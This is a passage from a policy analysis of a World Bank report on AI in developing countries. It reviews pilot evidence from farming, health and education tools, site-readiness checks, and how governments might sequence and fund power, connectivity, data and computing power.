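A government-led programme in India has since used AI for the same purpose, sending forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 2025. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers first tested the models on years outside their training data, using a definition of the monsoon's arrival that matters for planting. The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance. So farmers act on good forecasts and AI can produce them, but neither study measures how the AI forecasts affected farmers' incomes.

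Nuru is a phone app that checks cassava leaves for signs of disease or pests, and it works without a signal. Latifa Mrisho and colleagues (2020) compared it with people in East Africa. Nuru identified symptoms correctly 65 percent of the time, against 40 to 58 percent for agricultural extension officers and 18 to 31 percent for farmers. Checking six leaves per plant instead of one raised its accuracy to between 74 and 88 percent, so a little training in how to use it matters a good deal. The study did not measure the effect on harvests. Cassava viruses have no cure, so a farmer who finds one needs healthy cuttings to replant.

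Diabetes can damage the retina, and AI can detect this in photographs of the back of the eye. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) tested such a system at a specialist clinic in Bangladesh, using it on 51 randomly chosen clinic days and not on 54 others. With AI, specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour, 40 percent more than the 1.14 they completed without it. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The AI read images, and the 40 percent refers to visits per specialist per hour, but Gill's foreword describes "AI-generated medical imaging" that increased the number of patients screened per day. The result shows that AI can save scarce specialist time at a clinic that already has cameras, power and specialists.

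Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in 11 Thai clinics where nurses took the photographs. The system had been about as accurate as a specialist in laboratory tests. In its first six months in the clinics, it rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to assess, mostly because nurses had to work in rooms they could not darken. Patients without a usable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. The system also depended on the internet, and one clinic that lost its connection for two hours screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

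The technology was still useful in Thailand despite these problems. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later reported results for more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91 percent of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95 percent of the other patients. To get similar results, a clinic may need a curtain to darken the room as much as it needs a better model.

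### Whether the basics have to come first

Each of these tools got round some missing complements and relied on others.

| Tool | What it got round | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana, 2023 | Too few tutors, no computers, slow internet | Charged phones, mobile data, a supervised hour, pupils who read English |
| PROMPTS, Kenya, 2021–22 | No smartphone or mobile data | A charged phone, a signal, ability to read, staff to answer urgent questions, a health facility within reach |
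| Nuru, East Africa, 2020 | No signal, too few extension officers | A charged smartphone, clear views of several leaves, healthy cuttings |
| Monsoon forecasts, India, 2024 and 2025 | No computing power on the farm | Long weather records, a way to reach each farmer, money to change plans |
| Eye screening, Bangladesh, 2023 | Too little specialist time | A retinal camera, power, a trained operator, specialists to treat patients |
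| Eye screening, Thailand, 2018–19 | No eye specialist on site | A retinal camera, power, internet, a dark room, somewhere to refer patients |

The launch statement is therefore wrong if it means every site needs reliable power and broadband before AI can help. PROMPTS improved some kinds of care without broadband, and Nuru needs no connection. But these tools worked where most of the other basics were already in place. In the PROMPTS trial, 35 of the 40 facilities were hospitals, 90 percent of the women had their own phone, and 95 percent could easily read English or Swahili. Women without access to a phone could not take part. The Rori trial took place within one private school network under close supervision.

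The evidence therefore supports Gill's claim well where one or two of the basics are missing, but much less where nearly all of them are. IDRC's *Scaling health care access* reports that women without phones depend on friends and neighbours to pass on information from PROMPTS. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* found that knowledge and behaviour did not improve consistently, even in informal settlements where many mothers enrolled. More demanding uses of AI also need more of the basics. ICTworks describes one AI teaching programme that found backup power and reliable internet essential for keeping lessons going.

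### Whether workarounds delay better services

Cheap AI tools could make it easier for governments to put off investing in public services and infrastructure. A minister who can announce a health chatbot may feel less pressure to pay for midwives or a power line. Poor people could also end up with worse AI than everyone else. The World Bank concedes that small models do less than large ones, especially on complex or open-ended tasks, and that even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French.

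These tools cost too little to take much money from infrastructure. Enrolling 100,000 mothers in PROMPTS at $2.50 each would cost $250,000, enough to bring electricity to only about 1,500 people at the average cost of $170 each. Some tools also increase demand for public services. PROMPTS led more women to attend postnatal appointments, which gives a health ministry more reason to staff them. The danger is political, because a government may treat these tools as substitutes for the services people lack. It can reduce that danger by never counting a chatbot as a health service or an offline app as an internet connection, and by publishing a date by which each site using a workaround should get the power or connection it lacks.

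Weaker AI should be compared with the help people have now. Teachers in Sierra Leone use a commercial model through WhatsApp, so a cheap phone does not always mean a weak model. A pupil who is 12 today will have left school before many of the planned networks are ready. The World Bank argues that "good enough" should be "a floor to build on, not a ceiling". This is persuasive for writing lesson plans and identifying leaf diseases, but much less so for serious illness, where a wrong all-clear can stop someone from seeing a doctor. The Bank accepts that high-stakes tools must meet a higher standard, and a clinic that cannot meet it should wait.

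### Checking whether a tool fits a site

An AI tool can often be unusable even when each thing it depends on is usually available. If a tool needs a charged phone, a signal, a trained nurse and an open referral clinic, and each is independently available on 90 percent of days, all four are available on only 66 percent of days (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The checks below take a day or two at a typical site, and a ministry should do them before it pays for a full accuracy test.

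1. Put the phone in flight mode and try the tool. If it stops working, send 20 test questions at the busiest hour and count how many answers arrive within a minute.
2. Install it on the oldest phone that staff use and see whether the battery lasts the working day.
3. Ask five intended users to put a real question to it in their own language, without help, and then to explain the answer.
4. Have the usual staff take 50 photographs or recordings in the usual room. At the Thai rejection rate, about ten would be unusable.
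5. Trace what happens after the tool finds a problem. Find out who will treat the patient or supply the cuttings, how far away they are and what they charge.
6. Watch a session when nobody from the developer is present.
7. Agree on what staff will do when the tool is down, and make sure they can still do it.
8. Find out who will pay for messages, data, repairs and support staff after the pilot ends.

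If a tool fails one check, a small fix may be enough, such as a curtain, a power bank or a translation. If it fails several, a simpler tool, such as a voice line instead of an app, may suit the site better.

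## Deciding what to fund first

Checks like these usually reveal more needs than a government can pay for. The World Bank sets out its own order of work in a policy matrix, arranged by the three steps of adopting, adapting and advancing, and in a smaller table for individual agencies.

### The Bank's order of work

The table below condenses the matrix.

| Area | To adopt AI | To adapt it, add | To advance it, add |
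|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Cheap electricity, broadband and devices, with schools and public hubs first | Stronger grids, faster connections | Large-scale clean power, denser fibre |
| Data | Digital public records in standard formats | Local-language and industry data | Data for frontier research |
| Computing power | – | Cloud vouchers, shared and regional centres | Domestic data centres |
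| Business rules | Simple registration, access to foreign exchange | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Innovation | – | Research grants, incubators, public contracts open to local firms | International research partnerships |
| Basic skills | Reading programmes, teacher training, AI literacy | Regular updates to the curriculum | Nothing new |
| Advanced skills | – | Vocational and university reform, retraining | Frontier research programmes |

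For most low- and lower-middle-income countries, the World Bank considers the measures in the adoption column essential and says they should take up most of the countries' effort in the short to medium term. The overview puts more stress on adapting AI, which it says is likely to bring the biggest benefits. These positions are consistent if adapting AI brings the most benefit once people can use the result, but a finance minister who read only the overview might fund a language model before schools have electricity.

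The matrix does not rank the items within a column or give their costs, so a minister cannot use it to choose between funding power lines and reading lessons. The Bank advises starting with whichever shortage limits AI use the most, which again requires counting sites. The matrix also has no row for public institutions, although they are one of the four main gaps.

Some items in the adoption column cost almost nothing. In Ethiopia, a new firm has needed an office lease to get a tax number, which shuts out digital businesses run from home. A new start-up law addresses this, but as of March 2026 the government had not issued the rules to implement it. The benefits of such reforms may be modest. Firms that qualified for Tunisia's Startup Act were 18 percentage points more likely to survive than firms that did not, but they added only slightly more workers, an average of 2 compared with 1.8.

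For agencies, the order depends on how digital they already are.

| Agency | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: partly on paper, weak oversight | Start here | Targeted pilots | Not recommended |
| Connected: working digital systems, some oversight | Feasible | Start here | Rarely, with a strong case |
| Advanced: linked data, strong controls | Feasible | Default for many valuable uses | Selective strategic investments |

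This table is more useful than a national ranking because a tax office may be ready to adapt AI while the health ministry in the same country still works on paper. But the table has no thresholds, so an agency that wants a bigger budget can call itself "connected", and a vendor will probably support that claim. A lender could ask for evidence, such as the share of last month's cases that staff entered digitally and in full.

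Advancing comes last mainly because of its cost. According to the World Bank, Gill said at the report's launch that developing countries need neither large models nor big data centres to benefit from AI. Technology can also advance faster than a national project. Singapore's SEA-LION team set out to train models from scratch, then switched to customising open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and modify) once better ones appeared. Singapore could afford the change, but a poorer country that had already spent its whole technology budget on the first plan could not.

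### What adapting adds

Connecting a model to local documents is the cheaper of the two main ways to adapt it. When a nurse asks a question, for example, a program searches the health ministry's guidelines for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This requires well-organised documents but little computing power, and staff can update the guidelines without changing the model. The other way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on local examples. It requires good data, technical staff and powerful chips, though it takes far less time than training a model from scratch.

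The right way to adapt a tool depends on why it fails. The Nigerian tool recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical norms from richer countries, and local treatment guidelines might correct much of that. The British COVID-19 model failed in Viet Nam because the patients were different, so it would need Vietnamese patient records. A ministry would have to test either tool on local cases to discover the problem, so testing is the first thing to fund in any adaptation project.

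Language is the most common reason to adapt a model. The World Bank reports that models were about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. By 2025, the best models had narrowed the gap for the more widely spoken African languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on a multiple-choice exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 90 percent in French, 88 in Swahili and 81 in Yoruba. The faster version scored 88 percent in French but only 66 in Yoruba. Newer models are stronger still, so a ministry should test them before paying for a model of its own.

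These scores do not establish how well AI works in most African languages, because Swahili and Yoruba each have tens of millions of speakers and far more written text than most of the others. The exam also tests formal written language, whereas a farmer may ask a question aloud over a bad phone line. The faster version's results matter too, because a government serving millions of people will be tempted to choose a cheaper model.

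The shortage of data is worst for speech. According to the World Bank, most African languages have less than 10 hours of usable audio with a clear licence. In Malawi, the National Language Data Trust, a partnership between a World Bank programme and the country's research network, signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. These increased the supply of good audio in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of under $10 an hour. The cost was low because recording usually accounts for most of the cost of collecting speech, and broadcasters had already done it. Researchers can use the data for non-commercial purposes, but a start-up would need the paid subscription that the trust is developing. Developers may also have to pay for transcripts, since a system learns to turn speech into text from recordings paired with their text.

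Ethiopia's NextGen Agro-advisory programme shows how valuable local data can be. It uses machine learning to tailor farm advice to each plot, instead of giving a whole district the same advice. EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026) says the Bank's report cites wheat-yield gains of up to 38 percent. Independent trials on farms found gains of 14 to 20 percent over conventional recommendations, and extra net benefits of up to $665 per hectare. A government should plan on gains of 14 to 20 percent, because 38 percent is a maximum. Even 14 percent is a large gain for a farmer who receives the advice and can afford the recommended fertiliser.

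### Four ways to get computing power

Countries that only use existing tools do not need to buy computing power separately, because the price of the tool includes it. Countries that adapt models have four main options for getting it.

| Option | Example | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from a cloud company | Most firms today | Small or irregular needs | Bills in foreign currency, dependence on the supplier |
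| Subsidise access | India's AI mission, vouchers in Singapore and Chinese cities | A country with developers who lack money | Subsidising firms that would have paid anyway |
| Share a regional centre | African Union plans for joint financing | Small countries with similar rules | Slow agreement on costs and control |
| Build at home | India, Malaysia, Thailand | Steady demand, cheap power, skilled staff | An expensive building that stands half idle |

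Renting computing power is the sensible default, but paying for it can be difficult because many AI platforms accept only cards. In low-income countries, 8.5 percent of people have a debit card and 1.8 percent have a credit card. A government can negotiate a bulk contract with a cloud company, pay in dollars and let universities and start-ups pay for their use in local currency.

India's AI mission works on a larger scale. By late 2025 the government said it was offering more than 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised average price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Because private companies own and run the chips, the government avoids the cost of building data centres and can stop the subsidy if demand is lower than expected. Some Chinese cities give AI start-ups computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Few poor countries could afford that for more than a handful of firms,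 and the Bank recommends such subsidies only as a temporary measure.

Sharing a data centre across a region makes economic sense because a small country's developers will rarely keep one busy by themselves. Sharing requires common rules on privacy and cross-border data, which the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have begun to write. The Bank also mentions Estonia's "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg with the legal protection of an embassy. It backs up government records and services, so it is a better model for disaster recovery than for training AI.

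Whether to own chips or rent them depends mostly on how many hours they would be in use:

cost per useful hour = yearly cost ÷ (8,760 × share of hours in use)

Suppose an advanced chip costs $12,000 a year to own, including its share of the building, power and staff. If it is busy 80 percent of the time, each useful hour costs $1.71. At 20 percent, it costs $6.85. If renting costs $2.50 an hour, owning is cheaper only when the chip is busy more than about 55 percent of the time, so a university that trains a model twice a year should rent. These prices are illustrative and change quickly, but a government can do the same calculation with real quotes.

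Domestic data centres also give a country less control than their supporters claim. They keep data under local law, but the chips still come from abroad and a foreign company often runs the building. Data is not always safest at home, either. In the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine moved core government data to cloud providers abroad, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged large cloud facilities in the Gulf.

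### Data centres and basic services

The Bank's report is not quite consistent about data centres. The matrix lists domestic ones only under "advancing", while the overview says that private centres in larger middle-income countries can help local firms adapt AI, partly by making tools respond faster. The overview adds that developing countries now attract about 40 percent of new foreign investment projects in data centres, though this figure doesn't account for the projects' size. In both places, the condition is that a country has skilled staff, local start-ups and affordable power. Without them, the World Bank warns, the centre may become stranded.

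A small data centre that draws 10 megawatts around the clock uses 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to give 240,000 households the Tier 3 minimum of one kilowatt-hour each. Cancelling the centre would not necessarily light those homes, because the obstacle is often a lack of wires and money more than a lack of power stations. A centre that pays its bills on time can also help a utility finance new plants. The risk to other customers is greatest where the grid is already short of power and the government has promised the centre an uninterrupted supply, because they then take all the cuts.

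The Bank praises Malaysia for attracting large cloud companies through clear regulation. Many of their data centres are in the southern state of Johor, next to Singapore. In late 2024, state officials said they had rejected nearly 30 percent of applications to protect supplies of water and power. In July 2025, a new national electricity tariff raised costs for large data centres. That November, Johor stopped approving the designs that use the most water, which an official said could be up to 50 million litres a day. Malaysia still wants the industry, but it has had to reject some projects and charge more for power. It is an upper-middle-income country where nearly everyone has electricity, and a country with daily power cuts has much less room for error.

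Tax breaks deserve the same scrutiny, since a data centre employs few people once built. A $10 million tax break for a centre with 50 permanent staff costs $200,000 per job. Before agreeing to a tax break, a government should ask whether the company would have come anyway and whether it will pay the full cost of its power and water. The Bank warns that badly designed incentives can leave taxpayers with most of the risk while politically connected firms take the rewards.

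### What a million dollars buys

Suppose a district has 1,000 rural schools with eight teachers each, and $1 million to spend over three years on giving teachers an AI assistant. Of these schools, 320 have both power and internet, 360 have only power and 320 have neither. These figures match the earlier count for Sub-Saharan Africa in the case where every school with internet also has power.

At the Bangladeshi price quoted earlier, satellite internet costs $1,645 per school for three years. The other two costs are assumptions: $3,000 for an installed solar panel and battery, and $100 per teacher for training and follow-up visits.

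| Schools | What they lack | Cost per school |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | Training | $800 |
| 360 | Internet and training | $2,445 |
| 320 | Power, internet and training | $5,445 |

With $1 million, the district can make 624 schools ready if it begins with those that lack the least, or 183 if it begins with those that have nothing. Getting all 1,000 ready would cost about $2.9 million. The ranking does not depend on the exact prices, because schools with nothing need everything the others need plus solar panels.

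This approach puts the poorest places last. The district could reserve a quarter of the money for schools with nothing, which would make 45 of them ready but reduce the total number of ready schools from 624 to 567. That may well be a fair trade-off, especially as electricity also gives a school light and charges phones. A government that wants to help the poorest schools should choose the size of the reserve openly, so that voters can see who gains and how many fewer schools would be ready overall.

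The AI itself is the cheapest item. A teacher who asks ten questions a day for 190 days, at 2,000 tokens per question and answer, uses 3.8 million tokens a year. This would cost 27 cents at the Bank's price of $0.07 per million tokens for a model as good as the first ChatGPT, or about $13 with a model 50 times as expensive. Buying computing power would do little for these schools, because spending $1 million to rent about 46 advanced chips for a year, at $2.50 an hour each, would not connect any classrooms.

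At Malawi's cost per hour, 10,000 hours of local-language audio would cost up to $100,000, as much as connecting and training about 41 schools that already have power. One district could not justify that expense, but a national government might, because every school, clinic and farm advice line in the country could use the same data. Governments should therefore compare data projects with other national spending, and compare connections and training site by site.

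### Who pays

Private investors will pay for things that earn money, such as mobile networks in towns, data centres and some solar systems. They have little reason to pay for a village school's internet or a reading coach, so those fall to governments, donors and development banks. Lenders also find it easier to finance equipment than salaries, which affects what gets built, because much of the cost of making AI useful is salaries.

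In EconoTimes' *World Bank’s Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets* (2026), Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, calls the availability of capital "not really an issue". But Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that the Bank's own economists concluded that the poorest countries are burdened by debt and weak investment and have little capacity to build the infrastructure and skills they need. Both can be true, since capital available for profitable projects in Viet Nam does not help fund a school in South Sudan.

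The Bank's most prominent figure since August is $112 billion of mobilised private capital, which the World Bank's *Jobs, Small AI, and Private Capital* (2026) highlights in its account of the October annual meetings in Bangkok. "Mobilised" means that private investors put in the money alongside the Bank, not that the Bank lent it. The figure covers all the Bank's work and is not a commitment to AI. It is for the fiscal year that ended in June, before the Bank's report on AI came out. Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) says the amount more than tripled in fiscal year 2026, while EconoTimes puts it at about three times the level of three years earlier, a much slower rise.

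Banga gave only a general direction on the report's themes, telling the meeting that the Bank was "refocusing our investments on foundational skills, infrastructure, digital connectivity, and entrepreneurship". A government deciding what to fund also needs to know how much of that investment is new money, how much is grants and how much it would have to repay.

Much of the private money depends on guarantees. In return for a fee, a public institution promises to compensate an investor if, for example, war destroys a power plant or a government breaks a contract. The Bank's report recommends such guarantees for AI infrastructure in countries affected by conflict, where private insurers often refuse to cover the risk. It draws on a background paper, *De-Risking the Digital Foundations of AI*, by Mariana Dahan, Junaid Ahmad and David Savage. Coverage against war and civil disturbance made up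 75 percent of the political risk insurance that multilateral institutions issued in conflict-affected countries between 2010 and 2021.

Guarantees can attract investment that would not otherwise come, but they are not free. If a government guarantees a $10 million loan that has a one-in-ten chance of default, the expected cost is $1 million, even though nothing appears in this year's spending. Finance ministries should record that cost alongside the cost of grants.

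The Bank's interest is clearest here, because its own agency, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, sells political risk insurance. The Bank also has small AI tools to promote. Its brief *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), about how it is expanding such tools, appeared four months before the report recommended them. The advice that most countries should not build big data centres is easier to trust than the advice on guarantees, because it steers countries away from some of the largest loans they might have asked for. A borrower can test any of this advice by asking whether the Bank would recommend the same project if another lender were paying.

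### Criticism of the Bank's priorities

Eurodad, a European network of civil society groups that campaigns on debt, responded sharply to the Bangkok meetings in *AI, austerity and private profits* (2026). The paper is about the Bank's wider agenda and does not mention the report, but it challenges two ideas behind the report's spending advice.

The first is that small AI will create jobs. Banga says 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, while current projections are for only 420 million new jobs. According to Eurodad, the Bank presented its small AI approach and a strategy for small businesses as ways to create jobs at scale, but offered no evidence at the meetings of how many jobs they had created or how good those jobs were. The Bank's own report acknowledges that firm evidence of AI creating more and better jobs is hard to find, and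 its best trials of small AI measure test scores, antenatal visits and farm decisions. Those outcomes are good reasons to fund the tools, but a government should not count on the tools to employ its young people.

Eurodad also criticizes the reliance on private capital. María José Romero, who works on development finance there, argues that the Bank's approach "shifts risks onto already strained public balance sheets" and cannot replace public money for health and education. Eurodad wants immediate debt relief and more predictable public finance. Banga presented the Bank's case in Bangkok the day before Eurodad's statement. He argued that public budgets alone cannot close the gap, which does not address Romero's point about risk.

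Eurodad and the World Bank disagree more about who should pay than about what to fund. Eurodad is more persuasive on schools, clinics and the poorest countries, where there is little revenue to attract an investor and guarantees may add to a government's risks. Private companies can often finance mobile networks and urban power, so the Bank is more persuasive there. Debt relief would help many governments pay for the items in the adoption column, but they might spend the money on other things.

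### When to change the order

A spending plan should state in advance what would make the government revise it. The clearest sign is unused equipment. If a third of newly connected schools still do not use the assistant after a term, the government should pay for training, or for finding out whether teachers want the tool, before it buys more satellite terminals.

If the tool fails on local cases even where power, internet and training are in place, the government should fund adapting it before expanding access. Connecting another 300 schools to an assistant that handles the local language poorly would only spread the problem. If an ordinary commercial model matches the government's own on local tests, as may soon happen for languages like Swahili, the government should stop paying to train its own but keep the test data.

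Decisions about funding computing power should depend on steady demand, not on requests from foreign companies. If rented chips have been busy more than half the time for a year and developers are still waiting to use them, the government has a reason to get quotes for a shared or domestic centre. If power cuts become more frequent after a data centre opens, or the water utility starts rationing, the government should pause new approvals until the companies have paid for extra supply.

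Price changes can also reverse the order. A new mast might make mobile data cheaper than satellite internet for a hundred schools at once, or a battery shortage might double the cost of solar power. The district in the example should recalculate each year with new quotes, and move public money elsewhere once a private company starts serving villages without a subsidy.
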